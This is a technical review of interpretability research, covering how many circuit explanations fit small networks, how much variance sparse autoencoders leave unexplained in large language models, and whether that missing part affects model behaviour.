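Méloux and colleagues found a different difficulty when they asked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

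The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and these have different intermediate steps. To test whether a network uses such an algorithm, researchers use an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network that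 passed every such test, including at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

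Some of the alternative circuits are harmlessly redundant, and a complete explanation would list them all. Rival algorithms are a bigger problem because they make conflicting claims about the intermediate steps. XOR is also an easy test for an explanation to pass, since it has only four input combinations. With a language model, there are far more chances to refute a false explanation, but also far more parts from which to build one. Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem may not carry over to large models, but think that anyone who believes it doesn't has to show why.

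*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave apparently valid but mutually inconsistent explanations of the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that analysts have to make and concludes that evidence from circuits does not hold when those choices are reasonably changed.

### Reading an algorithm into a network

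*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows an extreme case of this in *causal abstraction*, the approach behind interchange interventions. Under this approach, an algorithm explains a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. A variable in the algorithm may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back into activations.

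Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm that solves the task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has enough neurons and layers for the algorithm's steps.

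The theorem holds because a sufficiently flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself. Since each input produces distinct activations, the map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would, and after a swap produce activations that lead to the required output. The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists. It might be an enormous lookup table that no one could learn from examples and that fails on new inputs.

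In experiments, however, Sutter and colleagues did learn such maps and tested them on held-out examples. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Flexible maps aligned a simple algorithm for this task with language models that still had random weights and couldn't do the task. With these maps, 100% of the interchange interventions gave the predicted result. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Whether a simple map works therefore seems to be evidence of what a network has learned, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

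This theorem and the XOR experiment both allow too many reductive explanations, rather than ruling them out. If a network's behaviour were irreducible, we would expect every explanation in terms of its parts to fail. The results are a problem for anyone who treats a perfect score as proof, because all 85 XOR circuits explain all of the network's behaviour, yet most of their interpretations contradict each other.

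Stricter standards might reduce the number of candidate explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend explanations that are simple, unify different observations, and are hard to vary, meaning that small changes make them fit worse or become more complicated. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, would require each component's description to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the component does, within a set tolerance. They would then prefer the shortest explanation that qualifies, though they admit that length depends partly on what the reader already knows. In the XOR experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation.

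Restrictions that exclude many false explanations can also exclude true ones. Allowing only linear maps, for example, excludes a true explanation if the network encodes something non-linearly, and whatever that explanation would have covered becomes part of the residue.

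## How much do sparse dictionaries leave unexplained?

Researchers have measured the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on many models, usually as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). With 20 to 130 latents active per token, large open SAEs mostly leave 10% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some published figures are far lower, but often only because a single very large, easily reconstructed component makes up most of the variance.

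### The first dictionaries for large models

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) reports that the SAEs Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its production models, explained at least 65% of the variance, an FVU of at most 35%. The largest SAE had 34 million latents, but about 22 million of these were "dead", meaning that they hardly ever activated.

In the same year, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) described an SAE with 16 million latents, only 7% of them dead, that reconstructs the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4 at a layer five sixths of the way through the network. Gao and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into GPT-4 to measure loss recovery. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the model's performance on the usual score, which uses replacing the activations with zeros as its baseline. They distrust this number because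 zeros damage the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" uses *pretraining compute recovered* as its preferred measure. The model's activations are replaced with the dictionary's reconstructions, and the resulting loss (average prediction error) is recorded. The measure is the compute needed to train a language model to that loss, divided by the compute used to train the original model. For GPT-4, the figure was 10%.

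The two scores are compatible. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and that it rises to 2.24 when reconstructions replace the activations and to 14 when zeros replace them. The reconstructions then recover 98% of the gap between 14 and 2. But if loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), a model trained with a tenth of the compute also has a loss of 2.24. Improving a good model's loss even slightly takes much more compute, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that the dictionary misses 90% of what GPT-4 has learned, though it does mean that the missing part matters for prediction.

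### Would a big enough dictionary leave nothing?

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and looked for a formula that predicts the error. For n latents, of which k are active on each token, they found

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

For a fixed k, the first part is a power law in n and the second part is a constant. With 32 active latents, the formula becomes

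FVU ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.199.

The formula gives 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.30 for 16.8 million, and the value approaches 0.20 as n grows without limit. Allowing 128 active latents lowers the value for 16.8 million latents to 0.23 and the limit to 0.18. The formula holds only while k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches the number of dimensions.

Even the part of the error that shrinks does so slowly. By this formula, an SAE with 32 active latents would need about a billion latents to reach an FVU of 0.25. Gao and colleagues found that the amount of training text an SAE needs grows roughly as n^0.65, and the compute needed to process each token also grows with n. If both trends continued, training the billion-latent SAE would take about 900 times as much compute as training one with 16.8 million latents. They also found that larger language models need larger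 dictionaries to reach the same error.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a power law plus a constant to SAEs for layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents. A curve of this kind, with illustrative values, is

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317),

where width is the number of latents. It gives about 0.31 at 16,384 latents, 0.22 at a million and 0.186 in the limit. At a million latents, the constant already makes up about 85% of the remaining error, so further growth would achieve little.

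The constant comes from extending a curve beyond the largest SAE in the data, and different curves can fit the same data. If the constant were a true floor, sparse dictionaries of this kind could never be complete, but nobody has observed a floor.

Two of OpenAI's dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, show the difficulty. Both use 32 active latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured an FVU of 17.7% for the one with 32,768 latents and 14.6% for the one with 131,072. Two power laws pass through both points. The one with no constant predicts an FVU of 7.6% at 16.8 million latents, and the one with a constant of 10% predicts 10.8%. At half a million latents the two curves differ by less than one percentage point, so even a third dictionary of that size might not settle which is right.

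Data from more widths would help, but few are available. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) studied 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models in *The Geometric Wall*. They could fit a constant only at the few layers with three or more widths, because most layers had only two.

The constant is also probably not a strict floor. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, because it could have a latent for every possible direction. Such a dictionary would be useless as an explanation, but it shows that the error depends on how many latents the dictionary has.

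The number of latents needed to reach a given FVU depends on the shape of the data. Suppose the activations lie on a circle around the origin, n latents point in evenly spaced directions around it, and one latent is active at a time. Every activation is then within an angle of π/n of the nearest latent, so the FVU is at most sin²(π/n), which is about 10% for 10 latents and 0.1% for 100. The FVU falls roughly as n^(−2). If the activations vary in m dimensions, it falls only as about n^(−2/m). For random noise in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's activations, halving the FVU would then take about 2³⁸⁴ times as many latents.

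As a control, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on Gaussian noise, which has no features to find. The error fell with dictionary width n as roughly n^(−0.04), compared with n^(−0.26) on real activations from GPT-2 small. At these rates, a dictionary a thousand times wider would remove 83% of the error on real activations but only 24% on noise. If real activations are a mixture of sparse features and something close to noise, the error from the noise-like part would look almost constant over any range of widths that researchers can practically train.

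The constant could therefore come from noise, which an explanation can ignore, or from structure that the model uses but that a few directions describe badly. Only the structure would support the pessimistic reading. We can't tell which it is from the constant alone, without knowing what the error contains and how it affects behaviour.

Zaher and colleagues favour a structural explanation. They found that the geometry of a layer's activations is a better predictor than the layer's depth of how quickly wider dictionaries help. They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial curved surfaces. A surface's dimension determined how fast the error fell, and its curvature determined how much error remained at the largest width. They call this result a "geometric wall", which is a little strong, since a hundred latents rebuild the circle above almost perfectly even though it is curved. If they are right,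 the wall limits descriptions made of a few straight directions, and a description that allowed for curves might avoid it.

### How 99.96% can leave a third unexplained

In many models, a few numbers in the activation vector are enormous at certain tokens, often the first token of the text. Early MLPs produce these *massive activations*, which cause attention heads to attend strongly to those tokens. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a few such tokens can account for nearly all of it. Most of the variance then lies along the *first principal component* (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most.

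Let V be the total variance and w₁ the share of it that lies along PC1. The variance outside PC1 is then (1 − w₁)V. The squared reconstruction error also splits into a part E₁ along PC1 and a part E₂ outside it, so that

total FVU = (E₁ + E₂) ÷ V,

FVU outside PC1 = E₂ ÷ ((1 − w₁)V).

An SAE has little trouble rebuilding one dominant direction. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, E₁ was less than 0.3% of the total error. Ignoring it gives

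FVU outside PC1 ≈ total FVU ÷ (1 − w₁).

This approximation matched their measurements to within 0.2%. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance at layer 14. An SAE with 14,336 latents, 64 of them active, has a total FVU of 0.037% there, so it explains 99.96% of the variance. Dividing 0.037% by the 0.112% of variance outside PC1 gives 33%, the share of that remaining variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

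The table shows results for seven of their models. Each SAE works on a middle layer, has four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and keeps at most 64 active.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | FVU outside PC1 with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
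| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |

The Qwen SAE has the lowest total FVU of the seven and the Gemma 2 9B SAE has the highest, but outside PC1 the Qwen SAE leaves the largest share of variance unexplained. These SAEs still do much better than the simpler method of rebuilding each token from its 64 strongest principal components. In Llama 3.1 8B, that method leaves 59% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, more than twice as much as the SAE does.

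PC1 matters, since a model can perform much worse without its massive activations. But a dictionary that reconstructs PC1 well may still reconstruct the other directions badly, and researchers hope to find most of the interpretable features in those directions.

The last column shows the effect of a correction that Delisle and Tan call *bypass*. They subtract the PC1 part from each activation, train an SAE on what remains, and add the exact PC1 part back before passing the reconstruction to the model. Bypass cuts the Qwen SAE's error outside PC1 by a third, and inserting the SAE's reconstructions into the model damages its predictions 44% less. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the ordinary Qwen SAE's 64 active latents were used to rebuild PC1, which left almost none for anything else. In the other models, bypass removes only 0.8% to 4.9% of the error outside PC1, so massive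 activations hide the residue in those models but cause little of it.

Bypass has a larger effect on which latents seem important. Researchers often rank latents by how much removing each one raises the model's loss. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in one SAE had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

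This happens because an SAE can rebuild PC1 in infinitely many ways. It can use one latent that points along PC1, or two latents that each point 60 degrees away from it on opposite sides, so that their sideways parts cancel. Removing one of the two leaves an error as long as the original vector, so that latent will look very important, although another training run could have produced a different pair. With bypass, the share of the top 50 latents that have a match in another run rises from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Over the whole dictionary, the share stays at 44–68%, so massive activations don't explain why so many ordinary latents differ between runs.

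Massive activations probably don't cause the constant in the GPT-4 formula, because Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to the same length before training, which removes most of the imbalance they cause. In OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, which use the same rescaling, the FVU outside PC1 is only about 1.03 times the total FVU.

### What current open dictionaries leave

Delisle and Tan also used Wikipedia text to test dictionaries that other groups had released. These include Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, and Qwen Scope, released in 2026. The next table compares them with two collections from 2024. For Qwen Scope, the L0 column gives the limit that the developers set, not a measured average.

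| Collection | Model and layer | Latents | L0 | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 131,072 | 58 | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 65,536 | 57 | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 11.3% | 24.8% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B, layer 22 | 65,536 | 62 | 17.1% | 23.2% |
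| Qwen Scope (extreme tokens excluded) | Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 18 | 65,536 | 50 | 32.9% | 33.7% |

The lower totals for Gemma Scope 2 are weak evidence of progress. Gemma 3 1B is much smaller than the other models, and smaller models' activations are easier to reconstruct. About half of the apparent advantage at layers 7 and 13 also disappears when PC1 is excluded. At layer 13, a dictionary with a quarter as many latents leaves 27.4% unexplained outside PC1, only slightly more than the 24.8% in the table. Cutting active latents from 60 to 21 raises the unexplained share to 33.5%. Within this range, sparsity matters more than dictionary size.

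The Qwen Scope results depend heavily on which tokens are included. Its developers left activations of extreme size out of the training data but did not publish their cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried several. At layer 7, with 50 active latents, the total FVU is 102% on all tokens, worse than always predicting the mean activation. Leaving out the most extreme 0.8% of tokens reduces it to 24%. At layer 18, the same exclusion raises the total from 23% to 33%. This is because the dictionary reconstructs the extreme tokens fairly well along PC1, and their huge variance had been hiding the error on the other tokens.

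## What is in the missing part, and does it affect behaviour?

When a dictionary leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, the missing part may be noise that has no effect on the output, or it may contain the values that determine the output. Researchers have tried to find out which by looking for patterns in the missing part and measuring what a model can still do without it.

### Predicting the error

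Engels and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predict an SAE's error from the activation it receives. They used SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations, of which they kept 97,000 for testing. With h for the activation and e = h − ĥ for the error, the regressions are

‖e‖² ≈ a · h + constant

e ≈ B h + constant.

The vector a predicts only the size of the error on a token, while the matrix B predicts the whole error vector. For the size of the error, R² (the share of variance the prediction accounts for) was mostly between 0.70 and 0.95, with lower values in the first and last few layers. For the error vector, R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents.

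Missing features would make an error predictable in this way. Suppose an activation h contains three perpendicular features, each either absent or present at strength 2, and the SAE has learned only two of them. The error is then the third feature's contribution, which B can recover exactly by projecting h onto that feature's direction. The squared error is 0 or 4, always twice the feature's strength, so a can predict the size exactly too. If the SAE has instead learned all three features but underestimates one of them whenever another is present, the error depends on a combination of features, and no matrix can predict it fully.

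The regression did more than correct the length of the SAE output. The Gemma SAEs return vectors that are about 10% too short, and a regression could score well just by lengthening them. Its predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation, but the angle between the two was about 60 degrees.

### The part that does not shrink

Engels and colleagues split the error into the predictable part, Bh, and the remainder, e − Bh, which they call "nonlinear error". A least-squares prediction is uncorrelated with whatever it leaves over, so the FVU splits in the same way:

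total FVU = FVU from the predictable part + FVU from the remainder.

At the middle layers of both Gemma models, widening the dictionary at a fixed sparsity reduced only the predictable part of the error, while the remainder stayed roughly constant. At other layers the remainder fell somewhat, but few SAEs are available there to check this.

For the SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the two parts are about equal in size. The illustrative scaling curve for that layer gives a total FVU of 0.31, so each part is about 0.155. If the remainder stays at 0.155, the predictable part falls to about 0.065 at a million latents and to 0.03 in the limit, where the remainder makes up more than four fifths of the error.

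The same pattern holds for individual tokens. Larger SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, and the remainder on a given token hardly changes with width. Researchers can therefore use smaller SAEs to predict roughly where a larger one will fail before training it.

### Are the two parts really different?

A regression always splits its target into a predicted part and a leftover, so the split alone doesn't show that the parts have different origins. Engels and colleagues ran three tests.

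They first applied the size regression to each part separately. The squared length of the remainder was clearly harder to predict from the activation than the squared length of the predictable part, as we would expect if the remainder contained fewer unlearned features.

They then trained a new SAE on each part of the error from the 16,384-latent dictionary. Both SAEs left much of the variance unexplained, with an FVU of 0.59 for the remainder and 0.54 for the predictable part. If the predictable part consisted mainly of sparse features that the original dictionary had too few latents to represent, a new SAE should leave much less than 54% of its variance unexplained, unless the features were too rare for it to learn. The predictable part may well also contain something dense, such as noise, because a linear map can extract noise from the activation if the noise occupies its own directions.

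The latents of these new SAEs also differed in how interpretable they were. A language model described each latent from text that activated it, then used the description to predict whether the latent would be active on other text. Latents from the predictable part scored about five percentage points higher. Differences of this size are hard to interpret because, in work cited by Shi and colleagues, SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values still scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

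In the last test, the researchers added one part of the error back to the reconstruction, inserted the result into the model and measured how much of the lost predictive performance returned. Each part restored about as much as its size would suggest, though the predictable part perhaps restored slightly more. The remainder therefore affects the model's predictions.

### Why "nonlinear" may overstate the finding

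The name "nonlinear error" suggests that the model itself represents some things non-linearly, in a form that no SAE can learn. Engels and colleagues offer a less dramatic account in an appendix, where they write the error as a sum of three terms:

error = dense part of the activation + features missing from the dictionary + mistakes on features in the dictionary.

One experiment tested which terms end up in the remainder by using an SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations, so that every feature in them was known. It passed these through the SAE again, adding noise to the artificial activations to represent the dense part and to the new reconstructions to represent the SAE's mistakes. The remainder correlated strongly with the amount of noise in the reconstructions (0.90) but only weakly with the amount in the activations (0.14).

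On this account, the SAE introduces most of the remainder. An SAE switches latents on and off at thresholds, so its error depends non-linearly on the activation even if the model represents every feature as a direction. But the artificial activations contained no curved features, so the test couldn't show where the error from such features would appear.

Attempts to shrink the remainder have had limited success. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for a better set of latents on each token. This reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the remainder almost unchanged. If the SAE introduces the remainder, the cause is probably the dictionary's directions or the limit on active latents, rather than how the encoder chooses latents.

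They also tried to predict the error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier points in the network. Those outputs predicted 4% to 14% of the remainder and 6% to 10% of the total error. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted half of the remainder, but this is less impressive than it looks because the remainder is by definition partly a function of the reconstruction.

### Rare, dense and curved features

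In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) considered whether SAEs fall short because of poor training, too few active latents, a dense signal, or a mistake in the basic assumptions. The regressions narrow down these explanations only slightly.

Rare features are the best explanation for the part of the error that shrinks as dictionaries get wider. In Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, whether an SAE had a latent for a particular chemical element, city, animal or food depended predictably on how often that thing occurred in text. A wider dictionary includes rarer things, so reducing this part of the error further takes more compute.

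Dense features are awkward for an SAE because they use up its allowance of active latents. A quantity that is positive or negative on every token needs two latents, one for each sign, and one of them is always active. If an SAE may use 60 latents per token, 40 such quantities leave only 20 for everything else. SAEs contain latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and often seem uninterpretable. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed most of these latents by changing the sparsity term to penalise them, and reconstruction error rose only slightly. So the SAEs didn't depend heavily on these latents, although the remaining ones may have come to represent some of the same information. Engels and colleagues suggest giving future SAEs a separate channel for dense signals. That would reduce the error, but researchers would still have to explain what the channel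 carried.

Curved features are more interesting for the emergence question, because they would mean that a list of separate directions is the wrong kind of description. In an earlier paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels and other colleagues found that Mistral and Llama represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Sunday is next to Monday, and the position on the circle encodes which day or month it is. The number of characters so far in a line of text is plausibly represented on a curve too, since neighbouring counts should have similar representations.

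If an SAE covers such a circle with ten evenly spaced latents, one active at a time, it leaves about 3.2% of the variance unexplained on average. The error changes sign at every latent as one moves around the circle, but a linear function of position rises and falls only once per turn. The best matrix B therefore predicts only about 3% of this error, and almost all of the error goes into the remainder. A researcher who saw only the regression could not distinguish this error from the SAE's mistakes on ordinary features.

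However, an SAE's error on a circle falls quickly as latents are added, and four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can rebuild any point in a plane exactly if two can be active at once. A few simple circles therefore don't explain well why the remainder does not shrink as dictionaries grow many times wider, unless the extra latents all represent other features. Surfaces that bend through many dimensions would explain it better, and some researchers now build dictionaries for curved features.

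Csordás and colleagues found stranger, "onion-like" features in recurrent networks trained on artificial sequences rather than language. No low-dimensional set of directions contains these features.

### Faults in the fit

Some of the missing part results from how researchers train SAEs. For example, training can make reconstructions too short, but this effect is small. Shortening every activation by 10% would by itself give an FVU of only 1%.

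Another fault, *feature absorption*, doesn't show up in the reconstruction error. *A is for Absorption* finds it in hundreds of SAEs and attributes it to the pressure for sparsity when features form a hierarchy, such as mathematics and algebra. A text about algebra is also about mathematics, so a faithful description needs two active latents. But the SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by putting both directions into the algebra latent and leaving the mathematics latent inactive, and the reconstruction can be just as good. The latent labelled "mathematics" then fails to fire on some mathematical texts, and its label doesn't explain why.

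Reconstruction error is also a poor sign of when a dictionary has finished training. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that, in a small transformer that does modular arithmetic, reconstruction loss stopped improving within 20 passes through the training data. At that point, dictionaries trained from different random starting points were no more alike than random dictionaries, but they kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 further passes. The paper reports the same delay in three Pythia language models. A dictionary can therefore reach its final FVU long before its latents settle, which makes it harder to attribute wrong-looking latents to the model.

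### Is the error worse than random damage?

Early evidence suggested that the information SAEs lose from a model's activations is especially important to its predictions. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either an SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original activation. He measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities by the KL divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's original probability and q its new one. The reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did.

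*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) traced most of this gap to how the random points were chosen. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose activations vary in only 50 of the 768 dimensions, and later layers respond only to those. Then only about 6.5% (50/768) of a random error's squared length affects later layers. An SAE's error lies entirely within the 50 dimensions, because both the activation and its reconstruction do. An SAE error of the same length therefore has about 15 times as much effective squared length, even if its direction within those 50 dimensions is random.

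A fair comparison needs random errors with the same spread as real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, tried to construct them by moving from the original activation towards another one. Lee and Heimersheim point out that this subtracts part of the original activation, which does extra damage, so they used the difference between two unrelated activations instead. At layer 6, SAE errors had nearly the same effect as these random errors for almost every sparsity level. At other layers the effects were less similar, and Lee and Heimersheim do not settle why.

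The correction refutes the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful. The errors are still harmful, since a typical change of the same size in directions in which activations normally vary also disturbs the predictions.

Even a dictionary that reconstructs every activation perfectly doesn't record which latents occur together, or at what strengths. This information apparently affects the model's output. GPT-2's output changes little when researchers move a real activation a short way, and faster when they move it further, as if each activation sat on a small plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by adding SAE latents together. These had no such plateaus, even when they matched statistical and geometric properties of real combinations, so real activations are not just "bags of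 SAE latents".

With other SAEs, a large error can have little effect. In 2024, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced *end-to-end SAEs*, whose training penalises changes in the model's output rather than the distance between activation and reconstruction. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs generally have a high reconstruction error but a low KL divergence. When they extended the error vectors at layer 6, the output changed little up to a length of around 50, then changed sharply. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82. An activation can therefore lose much of its variance with little change in the output, if the loss is in certain directions.

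However, an end-to-end SAE may achieve a low KL divergence by making the later layers compute the output differently than usual. Braun and colleagues therefore recommended a variant that is also trained to match the activations of later layers.

### A circuit without its error nodes

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) included the SAEs' reconstruction error in its circuits for subject–verb agreement, the ability to choose "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The nodes were SAE latents in the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, together with error nodes for each. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on the task.

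That count makes the explanation look better than it is, because a latent contributes one number along a known direction, while an error node contributes an entire vector whose contents are unknown. Marks and colleagues say that error nodes are too coarse for a fair comparison with neurons, so they also measured faithfulness without them. *RelP* (2025), a paper on a later method for finding circuits, repeated the check with the same kind of nodes. It reports that removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupts performance, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs does less damage.

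The difference makes sense because removing the SAE error from one MLP output still leaves the residual stream with what every other component wrote. Removing the error from the residual stream loses everything the SAE failed to capture from all the earlier layers, and this loss is repeated at each later layer. If each reconstruction kept 90% of the relevant information and the losses were independent, five in a row would keep 59%.

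The latents in these circuits also affect behaviour. In the *RelP* experiments, ablating a few of the nodes could drastically reduce performance, whereas the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia. The dictionaries had found parts that the behaviour needs, but not enough of them to sustain it on their own.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind ran the best-known test of whether the missing part matters in practice. They wanted to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, even when the user disguises the request. They expected SAEs to do well because a detector that relies on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

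The simplest detector is a *linear probe*, a single direction in activation space that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The team trained probes on layer 20 activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets. The test set included harmful prompts disguised in ways absent from the training data, and harmless tasks built on harmful text, such as listing synonyms for its key words. The team scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

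The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. Probes on a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Any of these failures might be due to the restriction to a few latents. The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, which avoids that restriction and directly tests the effect of the reconstruction error. On familiar prompts the score dropped by less than 0.002. On unfamiliar prompts it dropped by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the retrained SAE. The 0.048 drop means the probe went from misranking at most about one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty. The reconstructions kept enough information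 to separate the kinds of prompt seen in training, but lost some of the information that generalises.

It is less clear how far this counts against SAEs. Harmful intent may depend on many concepts at once and on what the labellers chose to count as harmful, so even a perfect dictionary might have no short combination of latents for it. The experiment also slightly favoured the linear probe. By inspecting SAE latents, the team noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they removed such giveaways before the comparison. Otherwise, the probe might have learned them. A probe can also succeed by using information that is present in an activation but that the model itself doesn't use.

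Other work supports the negative result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and Rajamanoharan (2025) found that SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that research, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority after these results. They still thought SAEs were useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and said it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

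### A small part with a large effect

An experiment that Anthropic published in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, separates variance from importance more sharply than any of these. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction in which a small change to an activation most raises that token's score, now or later in the text. They averaged over 1,000 prompts to find directions that make the model more likely to say a word in general, not just in one context. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment. The researchers call the set of points that can be built from a few of them, usually at most 25, the *J-space*. The J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the activation variance in every layer.

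They then tested what this small part does in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by asking the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the direction for "soccer" was active, and replacing it with the direction for "rugby" made the model say "Rugby". To test whether the J-space was special, they derived a vector for each concept by another method, from the activations that followed "Tell me about" and the concept's name. They split each vector into its J-space part, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. A second experiment used questions with an unspoken middle step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, and the J-space part held about 10% to 15% of the variance.

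| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: target among the top five outputs | Question with a middle step: target is the top output |
|---|---|---|
| The token directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else in the vector | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The researchers rescaled all the swaps in the naming experiment to the same length, which weakens the contrast between 59% and 5%. A part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so rescaling made its swap much larger than it would naturally be. The comparison shows that the J-space directions are far more effective at equal length. The last row is better evidence. When the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed, the other 93% of the vector lost its effect on what the model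 named, so it had been acting through the J-space.

The researchers defined the J-space by its effect on words, so its influence on what a model reports is partly built into the definition. This is less true of its role in the unspoken middle steps. The definition also covers only single-token concepts, so the full set of such representations may be larger.

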